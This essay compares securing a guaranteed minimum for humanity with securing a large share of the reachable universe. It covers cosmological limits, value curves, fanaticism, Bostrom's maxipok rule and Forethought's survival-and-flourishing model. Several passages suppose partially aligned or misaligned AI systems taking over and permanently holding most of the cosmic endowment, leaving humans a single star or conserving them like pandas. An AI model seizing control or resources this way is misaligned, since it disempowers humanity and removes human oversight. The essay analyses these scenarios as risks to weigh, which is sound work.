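# A Guaranteed Minimum or a Large Share: Priorities for Humanity's Long-Term Future When AI Alignment May Only Partly Succeed

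## The two aims and the quantities they use

People who want humanity's long-term future to go well can have two different aims. One is a guaranteed minimum, which means that humanity survives and keeps somewhere to live well, whatever else happens. The other is a large share, which means a better chance that most of the matter and energy within reach of Earth is put to good use. Much of the work toward one aim also serves the other, since extinction defeats both. But the best actions for each aim can differ, and the prospect of advanced AI makes the difference more pronounced, because powerful AI systems might care about humans a little and leave them alive with very little.

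Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard the best futures are to reach, illustrates this with a choice between two options. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of what the essay calls common-sense utopia: a hundred billion people at any one time, happy and free, with war and needless suffering gone and Earth's nature restored, within our solar system. The remaining 10% splits evenly between extinction and a future close to the best that humanity could achieve. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of that near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, with no chance of common-sense utopia. If the near-best future makes good use of most of the reachable universe, the ambitious option raises the chance of achieving that from 5% to 70%, but it gives up a likely good future within one solar system and raises the chance of extinction or dystopia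 from 5% to 30%.

To choose, one would want to know how one star compares with the rest, and what exactly the cautious option guarantees and to whom.

### The cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, wrote of "our great common endowment of negentropy", negentropy being roughly energy that can still do work. Stars use it up whether or not anyone is there to benefit. Bostrom wanted to show how many lives were at stake in settling space, and the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, was enough for that. He took it to hold about 10^13 stars, so at ten billion people per star it could hold 10^23 people at once. He added in a footnote that the supercluster is only a small part of what a civilisation could colonise.

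*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how much of the universe humanity could ever reach. The limit comes from the accelerating expansion of space. If a galaxy is far enough away, light sent towards it today will never arrive, because the space still ahead of the light expands too quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, so no ship could get there either.

Cosmologists put a number on this by measuring distances as they stand today, with later expansion factored out. On that measure, light that set off at the Big Bang can cover 62.9 billion light years and no more, even with unlimited time. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which is how far we can see in principle. The remaining 16.5 billion light years are the most that anything leaving now could cover, and they give the radius of what Ord calls the affectable universe. (People often put the limit at the distance where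 galaxies recede at the speed of light. That distance is 14.4 billion light years, and a signal can still catch some of the galaxies beyond it.)

Ord estimates that there are about 17.5 billion galaxies within the radius, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density of galaxies is uncertain. He puts the number of stars in them between 10^21 and 10^23, and Forethought uses the middle figure of 10^22. By the same count, the observable universe holds some 400 billion galaxies, so fewer than one in twenty are within reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary in the same place and concludes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph have already passed beyond it.

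Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit that assumes travel at very nearly the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation whose ships travel at no more than a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way. It would also have to use the matter it reached, and 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or plasma spread thinly between the galaxies. Other civilisations may already have taken some of the rest, and Bostrom warned that this becomes harder to rule out the larger the region one considers. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass that way, so a civilisation may be able to get far more energy from a star than the star would give off as light. The figure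 of 10^22 stars is best treated as a rough unit of size, accurate to within a factor of ten or so if travel is fast.

Parts of the endowment would also lose contact with one another over time. Ships could travel about 8.2 billion light years, half the full radius, and still return or send messages home. That inner region holds around 2 billion galaxies, and anyone who went farther could never return. The full reachable region also shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. In roughly 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be isolated, including our own group of about 55. Any division of the endowment, and any promise about how to use it, would therefore have to hold between parties who can no longer communicate.

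All these figures assume that dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord also considers what happens if the density changes. If it falls slowly, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If it falls fast enough for the acceleration to stop, there is no limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If it rises, expansion eventually tears even atoms apart, and a civilisation has much less time than it would if the density stayed constant.

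Recent data cast some doubt on the assumption. In *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed results from DESI, an instrument that maps the positions of galaxies. Combined with other observations, the results favour a changing dark energy at 2.8 to 3.8 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data are included. The reviewers called this intriguing but not yet conclusive. The final results of another big galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) fitted a model in which dark energy's density has recently begun to drop, and found a 93.8% probability that expansion will one day reverse into collapse. This probability depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and the best fit falls within the remaining 6.2%, where no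 collapse follows. For now the expansion is still accelerating, as Lea (2026) reported in June in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*.

If the universe were going to collapse, the time left, rather than a horizon, would limit what a civilisation could reach, and Gialamas's fit gives no date for the collapse. But most of this doesn't affect the comparison in the opening choice, because one star would still be a vanishingly small part of what a civilisation could reach unless the collapse came early by cosmic standards.

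### Why AI comes into it

Forethought argues that settlement beyond the solar system could start within years or decades if AI drives an explosive expansion of industry. It also argues that the first wave of settlement would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, which is why the division of the cosmos matters now. AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might last months or decades.

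Alignment is the degree to which AI systems pursue what humans want or what is good for humans. It is partial when powerful AI systems give human interests some but not full weight. Such a system might spare the Earth, or even provide generously for its inhabitants, while using the rest of the endowment for its own purposes. Discussions often leave out this middle case and assume that AI systems will either serve human interests or displace humans.

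What happens during takeoff could also be very hard to undo. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats the arrival of AI with general human-level ability as a likely moment of lock-in, especially if control passes from humans to AI at that point. Lock-in means entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

The worst lock-ins count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The second half of the definition covers catastrophes with survivors, such as a global totalitarian regime that never falls. Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but never again controls more than a small share of the endowment, is usually included too. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) lists it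 with extinction among the outcomes that a strategy aimed only at survival has to prevent.

### What a minimum guarantees, and to whom

People who say they want to secure a minimum, or a floor, can mean quite different guarantees.

A guaranteed minimum may mean that humanity as a whole keeps something. Common-sense utopia easily meets this standard. So does a solar system owned by one immortal dictator, with everyone else alive only as long as the dictator allows, because the guarantee doesn't cover how resources are divided among people.

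They may instead mean that each state, or each person, keeps something, which is a guarantee about distribution. Because the endowment is so large, a floor for individuals can be lavish by any present standard and still leave the use of almost all the endowment undecided. An equal split of 10^22 stars among ten billion people would give each person a trillion stars. Guaranteeing each person a millionth of that share would still give everyone a million stars, and would use only a millionth of the endowment in total.

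Or they may mean only that the outcome avoids existential catastrophe, as in Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". This sets a threshold for the future as a whole and does not guarantee anyone any particular resources.

This last guarantee can differ greatly from a floor for the species. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a misaligned AI takes over and makes a future of almost no value, but it conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as humans have conserved the giant panda. Humanity has kept something, but the outcome is still an existential catastrophe. A future could also use the whole endowment very well after a handful of states had excluded all the others from the bargain. That would be an OK outcome even though most states' floors had failed.

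Common-sense utopia is hard to classify. Suppose a hundred billion people live wonderfully around the Sun, and AI systems permanently hold every other star. By the definition above, those people are permanently disempowered. Whether they have also suffered an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lay in the other stars, and we can't determine that from the word "drastically" in Bostrom's definition. People who agree on every physical fact about this future could still disagree about whether it is the minimum they hoped to secure or the disaster they hoped to prevent.

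### A share of resources and a share of value

A group's share is the fraction of the cosmic endowment that it controls. The fraction of achievable value that it realises is a different quantity and needs a separate scale, which Forethought defines using gambles. Extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0, and a best feasible future has a value of 1, where "best feasible" means about as good as the top one in ten thousand of the ways things might go. To value any other future, Forethought uses the gamble between these two outcomes that is exactly as good as having that future for certain. The future's value is the gamble's probability of a best feasible future. For instance, a future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction.

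The fraction of the endowment a civilisation controls can differ greatly from the fraction of achievable value it realises. Suppose that good things add value up to a ceiling of 1, and bad things separately subtract value in the same way, down to −1. Suppose also that common-sense utopia, with one star's worth of good things and nothing bad, scores 0.6. If a civilisation settles all 10^22 stars and everything goes well except around one star, where things are as bad as they are good elsewhere, the good comes to almost exactly 1 and the bad to −0.6, for a total of about 0.4. This civilisation controls the entire endowment but realises less than half of the achievable value, while common-sense utopia scores 0.6 with one part in 10^22 of the resources.

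On a view that simply adds everything up, the one bad star would make no visible difference, and common-sense utopia would score practically zero. So someone who says that humanity "gets half" also has to specify which quantity they are measuring.

### A scale of outcomes

Five kinds of outcome cover the ground between the best and the worst.

| Outcome | What humanity holds | For example |
|---|---|---|
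| Worse than nothing | Any share, or none | A future in which suffering outweighs everything good |
| Nothing | No share, and no successor worth having | Extinction |
| A tiny share | From one planet or star (about 1 part in 10^22) up to a galaxy (1 part in 20 billion) or somewhat more | Common-sense utopia, with AI systems holding the rest |
| A substantial share | Around a tenth to a half | Two to ten billion galaxies in human hands |
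| Nearly everything | Nine tenths or more | Humanity settles the reachable universe and directs its use |

The border between a tiny and a substantial share is a matter of judgement. A thousandth of the endowment is twenty million galaxies, which is hard to call tiny, yet it leaves 99.9% to someone else. Shares are fractions of what anyone from Earth could reach, so if ships turn out to be slow, the endowment shrinks and a given share contains fewer galaxies.

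Four of the rows are ranked by resources, but the top row, "worse than nothing", is defined by value and could apply to a single planet or to every galaxy in reach. Researchers call its extreme form an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. How far below zero such futures fall is disputed. In one illustration, Forethought sets the best feasible future at 1 on every moral view it compares, and the worst at −1 on some views and −10,000 on another. If the worst is −1, the ambitious option's 10% chance of dystopia could cancel at most a seventh of the value added by its 70% chance of a near-best future. If the worst is −10,000, a 10% chance of a dystopia even a thousandth as bad would outweigh all of that added value.

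## How much of the achievable value a small share could hold

How much value a small share could hold depends on how much each additional star adds. If every star adds as much as the first, humanity would lose nearly all the achievable value by keeping only one star in 10^22. But if the first star provides most of that value, losing the others would matter little.

The gambles behind the 0-to-1 scale of value can show which of these someone believes. If they find common-sense utopia for certain exactly as good as an 80% chance of a best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction, they value common-sense utopia at 0.8. This method only works for people whose preferences meet certain conditions, which include being able to compare any two gambles and never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some moral views fail these conditions.

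Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, uses this scale to argue that the best futures are a narrow target. It calls a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. A moral view is "fussy" if, by its standards, very few futures would be mostly great without a serious effort to bring about the best, and "easygoing" if many would be. The hope that a guaranteed minimum would secure most of the achievable value depends on an easygoing view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think hardly any plausible view is easygoing.

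### Linear, logarithmic and bounded views

Suppose humanity makes ideal use of n of the N = 10^22 stars within reach, and nobody puts the rest to good use.

On a linear view, the value of this future is n/N. The Milky Way is one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, so an ideal society that filled it would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve one part in 10^22. Total utilitarianism, the standard example of a linear view, ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Part of its appeal is that the value of one place doesn't depend on what happens in another, so a planet of flourishing people is worth just as much whether or not a billion others like it exist.

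On a logarithmic view, the fraction of the best feasible value achieved is log(1 + n)/log(1 + N). Once n is large, each tenfold increase in resources adds roughly 4.5 percentage points. One star gives 1.4% of the best feasible value and the Milky Way gives 53%. These figures assume that returns start to diminish at around one star. If returns start to diminish at around one galaxy, the Milky Way gives only 3%.

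On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling. Forethought uses 0.8 as an illustrative value for common-sense utopia on such a view. A simple curve that fits this is 1 − 0.2^n, where n is the number of stars. One star gives 80% of the ceiling, two give 96%, and three give 99.2%.

| What humanity uses ideally | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 part in 10^22 | 1.4% | 80% |
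| The Milky Way | 1 part in 20 billion | 53% | Almost 100% |
| A tenth of the endowment | 10% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Half of the endowment | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Going from a tenth of the endowment to half of it is a huge gain on the linear view, a gain of about three percentage points on the logarithmic one, and no gain worth mentioning on the bounded one. (Middling shares can have middling value on a linear view, which matters for the claim, known as Dichotomy, that likely futures are almost all near worthless or near the best.)

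The logarithmic curve above is hard to reconcile with the view that a common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. To give one star a value of 0.8, returns would have to start diminishing at about 10^-88 of a star, far less than an atom. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sets aside every view on which value has diminishing returns but no upper limit. Such views give up the independence between places that makes linear views attractive, and they still allow a tiny chance of a vast payoff to outweigh a guaranteed good outcome. The second objection is weaker than it looks here, because on the logarithmic curve a 0.001% chance of success would beat a guaranteed star only if success produced about 10^30,000 stars, far more than the reachable universe contains.

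Linear views may also be less linear in practice. MacAskill notes that a classical utilitarian might care most about the chance of creating infinite value, or about deals with civilisations that humanity can never reach. They would try the most promising avenues first, so extra resources would add less and less value. But the view would still be fussy, because resources would have to go to a very unusual purpose for the future to count as good.

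### Why size is not enough

The table assumes ideal use, and a civilisation could be rich, free and peaceful and still use its resources badly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways this could happen. For example, digital minds might come to outnumber biological people. If people own them as they own software today, those minds might have far worse lives than they could have had. If they get full rights, including votes, they could soon be the majority and control most of society, and someone who thinks human values have special importance might see that as the loss of almost everything. Population size raises a similar problem. On the total view, the ideal might be an enormous number of people who are each somewhat less well off. On a critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above some threshold, that same population could be worth much less. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable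 view, and the people living with the mistake might not notice it.

To show how such mistakes could compound, the essay treats the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One serious failure can ruin a future that does well on everything else, much as chronic pain can ruin an otherwise fortunate life. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the future at the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48. If that counts as the best feasible future, about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

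The results of this toy model depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A civilisation that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population ethics too. If the five factors always moved together, the expected value would be 1/6, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. If the factors added up instead of multiplying, a flaw in one of them would reduce the total by at most a fifth. The model shows how a future can score well on average across the factors and still have low overall value, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a good future is.

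The essay also claims that the best uses of resources achieve far more than typical ones. Some of its evidence comes from wealth, city sizes and global health programmes, where a few cases far exceed the rest. It also cites a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak support for a claim about what a civilisation could do with galaxies, because memories of intensity are hard to compare and the survey covered only human minds.

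A better argument starts from the linear view. If each place contributes independently to total value, then some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the ideal is to make as many copies of it as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Perhaps only a small fraction of the astronomical number of things one could build achieve even half as much value per unit, so a civilisation that wasn't looking for them would probably miss them.

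On a linear view, the value of the future is the size of humanity's share multiplied by the quality of its use. If humanity holds half the endowment but gets 1% of the possible value from each star, the future is worth 0.005 of the achievable total. A tenth of the endowment in ideal use would be twenty times better. On a bounded view, quantity can make up for poor use. Half the endowment used at a billionth of the best efficiency is still equivalent to five trillion stars in ideal use, which is enough to bring value very close to the ceiling. A large share therefore protects against using resources badly, as long as none of those uses does harm.

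### The case for a ceiling

Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On a linear view of value, the gamble is about 10^17 times as good. Most people would find that absurd, and Forethought accepts that this is a reason to think value has an upper limit.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of a large enough payoff is better than the guarantee. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for a hundred years with a probability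 of 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and removes only 0.1% of the remaining chance. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

There are only three ways to respond. One can refuse a trade at some point in the series, even though the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny loss of probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. One can accept the whole series, which they call recklessness and others call fanaticism. Or one can deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than it started with. A ceiling on value is probably the most natural reason to refuse, because near the ceiling ten times as many years are barely better and don't justify even a small risk.

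The St Petersburg gamble, which Francis sets out in years of life in *Summary*, is another reason to want a ceiling on value. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the player gets 2^n years, where n is the number of heads. Getting no heads has a chance of 1/2 and pays one year, getting one head has a chance of 1/4 and pays two years, and so on. Each result adds half a year to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected years should therefore prefer the gamble to any finite number of years, even though every result is finite. If value is logarithmic in years, this gamble has a finite expected value, but payoffs that grow much faster, such as 2^(2^n) years, make it infinite again. If value has a ceiling, the expected value is finite whatever the payoffs. On the curve 1 − 0.2^x, where x is the number of years, the original gamble is as good as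 about 1.4 years for certain.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism isn't a mistake and points out that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Wilkinson also argues that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Under the bounded curve above, multiplying them by ten can reverse the ranking. A 90% chance of two stars is worth 0.864, which is more than the 0.8 for one certain star, but a 90% chance of twenty stars is worth 0.9, which is less than the value of ten certain stars, almost 1.

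Wilkinson assumes in this argument that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives. Anyone who thinks the twentieth star adds less value than the first rejects that assumption, and can say that the two choices have different stakes.

The dependence on distant events is harder to explain away. If there is a ceiling on total value, the importance of a new life depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling, and therefore on what happened in ancient Egypt or in galaxies nobody can reach. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which one option would create a trillion times as many lives as another, with a trillion times the probability. Yet the first option may not rank as better, because in the circumstances where it would succeed, a distant galaxy that the choice does not affect already contains many good lives.

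Philosophers disagree about these results. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied in full generality. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett defends common sense against the recent arguments for fanaticism.

A person can also keep a linear view of value without accepting every long shot. MacAskill notes that someone can judge a gamble to be more valuable and still decline it, since there may be a moral rule against such gambles. Another approach is to ignore extreme outcomes below some threshold of probability, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in ten thousand, we would ignore the 0.001% chance but still count a 70% chance of a near-best future. Beckstead and Thomas think ignoring small probabilities in this way is an especially implausible form of timidity. Still, the worry about tiny probabilities gives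 little reason to reject a linear view when the chance of a large share is substantial, as it is in the cautious and ambitious options at the start.

### What the ceiling covers

The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole. According to leading cosmological theories, the universe extends far beyond what telescopes can see and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can therefore change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough change. Suppose that total value is x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of good measured in stars in ideal use, and that the rest of the universe contains 10^30 stars' worth. The first star gets halfway to the ceiling, but by the time humanity adds its own stars, its last is worth as much as its first to within two parts in a hundred million. Moorhouse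 and MacAskill conclude that people with this kind of bounded view should act as if value were linear.

The conclusion holds for many curves but not for all. One exception is 1 − 0.2^x, where the good that exists elsewhere shrinks every gain humanity could make by the same factor, so humanity's first star still brings 80% of everything it could add. But this curve falls steeply when humanity does more harm than good. One star's worth of net harm scores −4, and ten stars' worth scores about −10 million. Someone who uses this curve to justify settling for a small share will therefore have to prioritize avoiding very bad futures over nearly everything else.

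The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. If the ceiling is low enough, common-sense utopia can be mostly great. But this conflicts with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows the conflict with a coin toss. The numbers are the goodness of the whole world, and x is any positive amount.

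| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

A gives 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while B gives 10 on heads and 20 + x on tails. B stochastically dominates A, because both give a half chance of 10 and B's other outcome is better. Doing nothing would give 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 20 + x on tails. Someone who thinks a difference of 10 is worth more than half the ceiling will choose A however large x is, because a half chance of any difference is worth at most half the ceiling.

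Greaves and colleagues conclude that no one who cares only about how good the world is could have such preferences. They make a similar point about groups, using an example in which two people each choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option saves two lives and does some small harm, while the risky option saves either four lives or none. The two risky options are linked so that exactly one succeeds. People who dislike risk in the difference they make may both choose the safe option if the harm is small enough. Together they then save four lives and do the harm twice, when both taking the risky option would have saved four lives and done no harm.

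Stochastic dominance is hard to give up, since people who disagree about almost everything else here accept it. Wilkinson uses it to defend fanaticism, while Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) bases an alternative to maximising expected value on it, partly to avoid pursuing tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. *Better difference-making views* proposes some repairs, such as ignoring which result occurs in which state of the world. With that change, A loses its advantage in the coin toss, but the view no longer depends on the difference made in each possible case, which was the original idea.

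### Adding up good and bad

Even with a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, one still has to decide how to combine good and bad. Let v be the bounded value curve, g the amount of good and b the amount of bad, both measured in stars. Good and bad can be valued separately and then added, as v(g) + v(−b), so that each has its own limit. They can also be valued jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve, as v(g − b).

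Suppose the curve treats good and bad alike, so that one star's worth of bad scores −0.8. Compare ten stars of good and one of bad with five stars of good and no bad. Joint addition gives almost 1 in both cases, though the first is very slightly higher. Separate addition gives 0.2 for the first and almost 1 for the second.

One bad star in 10^22 matters so much in the previous section's example because of separate addition. With common-sense utopia valued at 0.8, less than half a star's worth of bad is enough to stop a civilisation that fills the reachable universe from being mostly great. For comparison, MacAskill puts the world's total wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10^22 of that is a few millionths of a cent.

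If goods and bads are added up separately, growth can make a future worse. Suppose 1% of what a civilisation builds is bad. On the same curve, its value peaks at about 0.95 with around three stars, falls to 0.2 with a hundred, and is practically zero with a thousand. This happens because the good reaches its ceiling early, while the bad keeps growing until it reaches a limit of the same size. Anyone who holds this view should want a small, nearly flawless civilisation, and a larger share only if people can keep almost all harm out of it.

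Joint addition avoids this, since 99 parts of good easily outweigh one part of bad at any size. But it has another odd consequence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Under joint addition, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough flourishing elsewhere to balance it exactly is as good as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great. It is hard to believe that one star could make so much difference.

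So according to the essay, a view is easygoing only if it sets a low upper limit on the difference humanity makes and adds good and bad together. This is a narrow set of views, though someone with a strong intuition in favour of common-sense utopia may think it worth accepting scale tipping and the violation of dominance. Anyone unsure which view is right also has to decide how to weigh the views against each other.

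### Badness without a limit

A limit on how good things can get doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on badness, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that such a limit would permit terrible choices. In a world already close to it, more suffering would make things almost no worse, so if good and bad are added up separately, people could justify any amount of further suffering for the sake of a small amount of good.

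Without a limit on how bad a future can score, the worst futures dominate the calculation. Suppose good has a ceiling of 1, one star's worth of bad scores −0.8, and each further star's worth is equally bad. A reachable universe full of misery then scores about −8 × 10^21. A probability of that future of little more than one in 10^22 would outweigh a near-certain best feasible future. This is fanaticism again, applied to harm. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the principle for both good and bad outcomes. For every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

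On such a view, the most important minimum is a guarantee against astronomical suffering. Guaranteeing humanity a star or a galaxy wouldn't be enough, even if everyone there lived wonderfully, because the suffering could happen in the rest of the endowment, under someone else's control. The guarantee would have to limit what the other owners do. Extinction, which has a value of 0, might be preferable to a future with a small risk of the worst outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this implication counts against views that limit how good a future can be but not how bad. They also note that extinction might not be better if aliens would settle the same region and were more likely than humans to fill it with misery.

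Bad things can also deserve extra weight without always outweighing good ones. In draft work that accounts for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. He expects people to pass up chances to create good far more often than they create bad, and he thinks the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that work on achieving very good futures is generally the higher priority, though he says he is far from certain.

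## Whether raising the chance of an acceptable outcome is enough

MacAskill's suspicion conflicts with Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. Under this rule, it doesn't matter how good an acceptable future is. That would be fine if all acceptable futures were about equally good, or if nothing people do now could affect which one comes about.

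### The reasoning behind maxipok

Bostrom began in 2003 with the cost of delay. He estimated that every second without settlement of the Virgo Supercluster loses more than 10^13 potential lives, even counting only biological humans. This looks like a reason to speed up technology. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. A catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether loses far more. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. (Someone who cares only about people alive today would have to balance safety against speed, because those people gain nothing from a settlement that begins after their deaths.)

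Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* showed that the argument works even without space settlement. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could live lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom therefore proposed maxipok as a guide for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity.

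Maxipok differs greatly from maximin, the rule of making the worst case as good as possible. Some existential risk will always remain, so the worst case is imminent extinction whatever anyone does. As Bostrom points out, maximin would then imply that everyone should enjoy the time left. Maxipok depends on probabilities, so it can favour an action that leaves the worst case as bad as before.

The large numbers that make a catastrophe such an enormous loss can also make small improvements to people's lives very valuable. If 10^16 people are going to live, making all their lives 1% better is worth as much as a hundred trillion lives, a million times the gain in Bostrom's example. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) makes the general objection that Bostrom's argument supports maximising humanity's long-term potential but doesn't single out reducing existential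 risk, since many kinds of action might serve that goal.

### An action's effect in two parts

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi made the objection more precise in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026. They split the expected gain from an action into two parts:

Gain from x = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action, and b is a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they could have spent on x. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the action and the baseline. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in each case if no catastrophe happens. The formula sets the value of an existential catastrophe at 0.

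The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok ranks actions by the first part alone. This is a good guide only if actions with nearly the greatest total impact also have nearly the greatest existential impact, at least in the decisions that matter most.

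MacAskill and Assadi give an example where raising the chance of an acceptable outcome is not enough. In their example, advanced bioweapons have made it possible for a small terrorist group to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments could cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. But this would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

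Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without a world government. Without the government, the chance of survival (Pb) is 0.99 and the value of the future given survival (Kb) is 1. With it, the chance of survival (Px) is 1 and the value given survival (Kx) is 0.95. The existential impact of forming the government is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Under maxipok, forming the government is still better, because only the gain of 0.01 counts.

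Forming the government would instead be right if the risk of extinction were above 5%, or if the same 1% risk recurred every century for six centuries, since humanity's chance of surviving all six would be only about 94%. And if authoritarian control destroyed most of the future's value, the government would itself be an existential catastrophe, so maxipok would count that loss too. The example therefore works only if the loss outweighs the reduction in risk but is too small to count as "drastic". A permanent loss of 5% meets both conditions, and it isn't hard to imagine institutions that would cause one.

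The formula is also limited because it gives every catastrophe the same value. Suppose an AI system will take over no matter what anyone does, but some work could make it treat the survivors better or cause less suffering elsewhere. Neither part of the formula would give that work any value, although it could matter a great deal to the people affected.

### Survival and flourishing

The same approach can compare whole problems. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* separates Surviving (S), the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, from Flourishing (F), the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives this by assuming that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance then multiplies the value of every option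 equally, so it drops out of the comparison.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to his own views and give the future an expected value of 0.08. Ending the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as ending the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

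Progress on one problem makes the other more valuable to solve. Once surviving futures are close to the best feasible future, eliminating a 20% risk to survival is worth 0.2 instead of 0.02. Someone who expects others to improve the future greatly therefore has more reason to work on survival.

The comparison changes if the risk is much higher. With F still at 10%, it looks like this:

| Risk of existential catastrophe | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from reaching the best future | Value of F that would match ending the risk |
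|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.045 | Impossible |

Flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. With F at 10%, that is true for any risk below 90%. But if the risk is 50%, matching the benefit of eliminating it would require doubling F, which is much harder than raising F by a quarter. In 2013, Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% total risk for the century as fairly typical, but stressed how subjective they were. Someone who thinks humanity will probably fail to align advanced AI would put the risk far higher.

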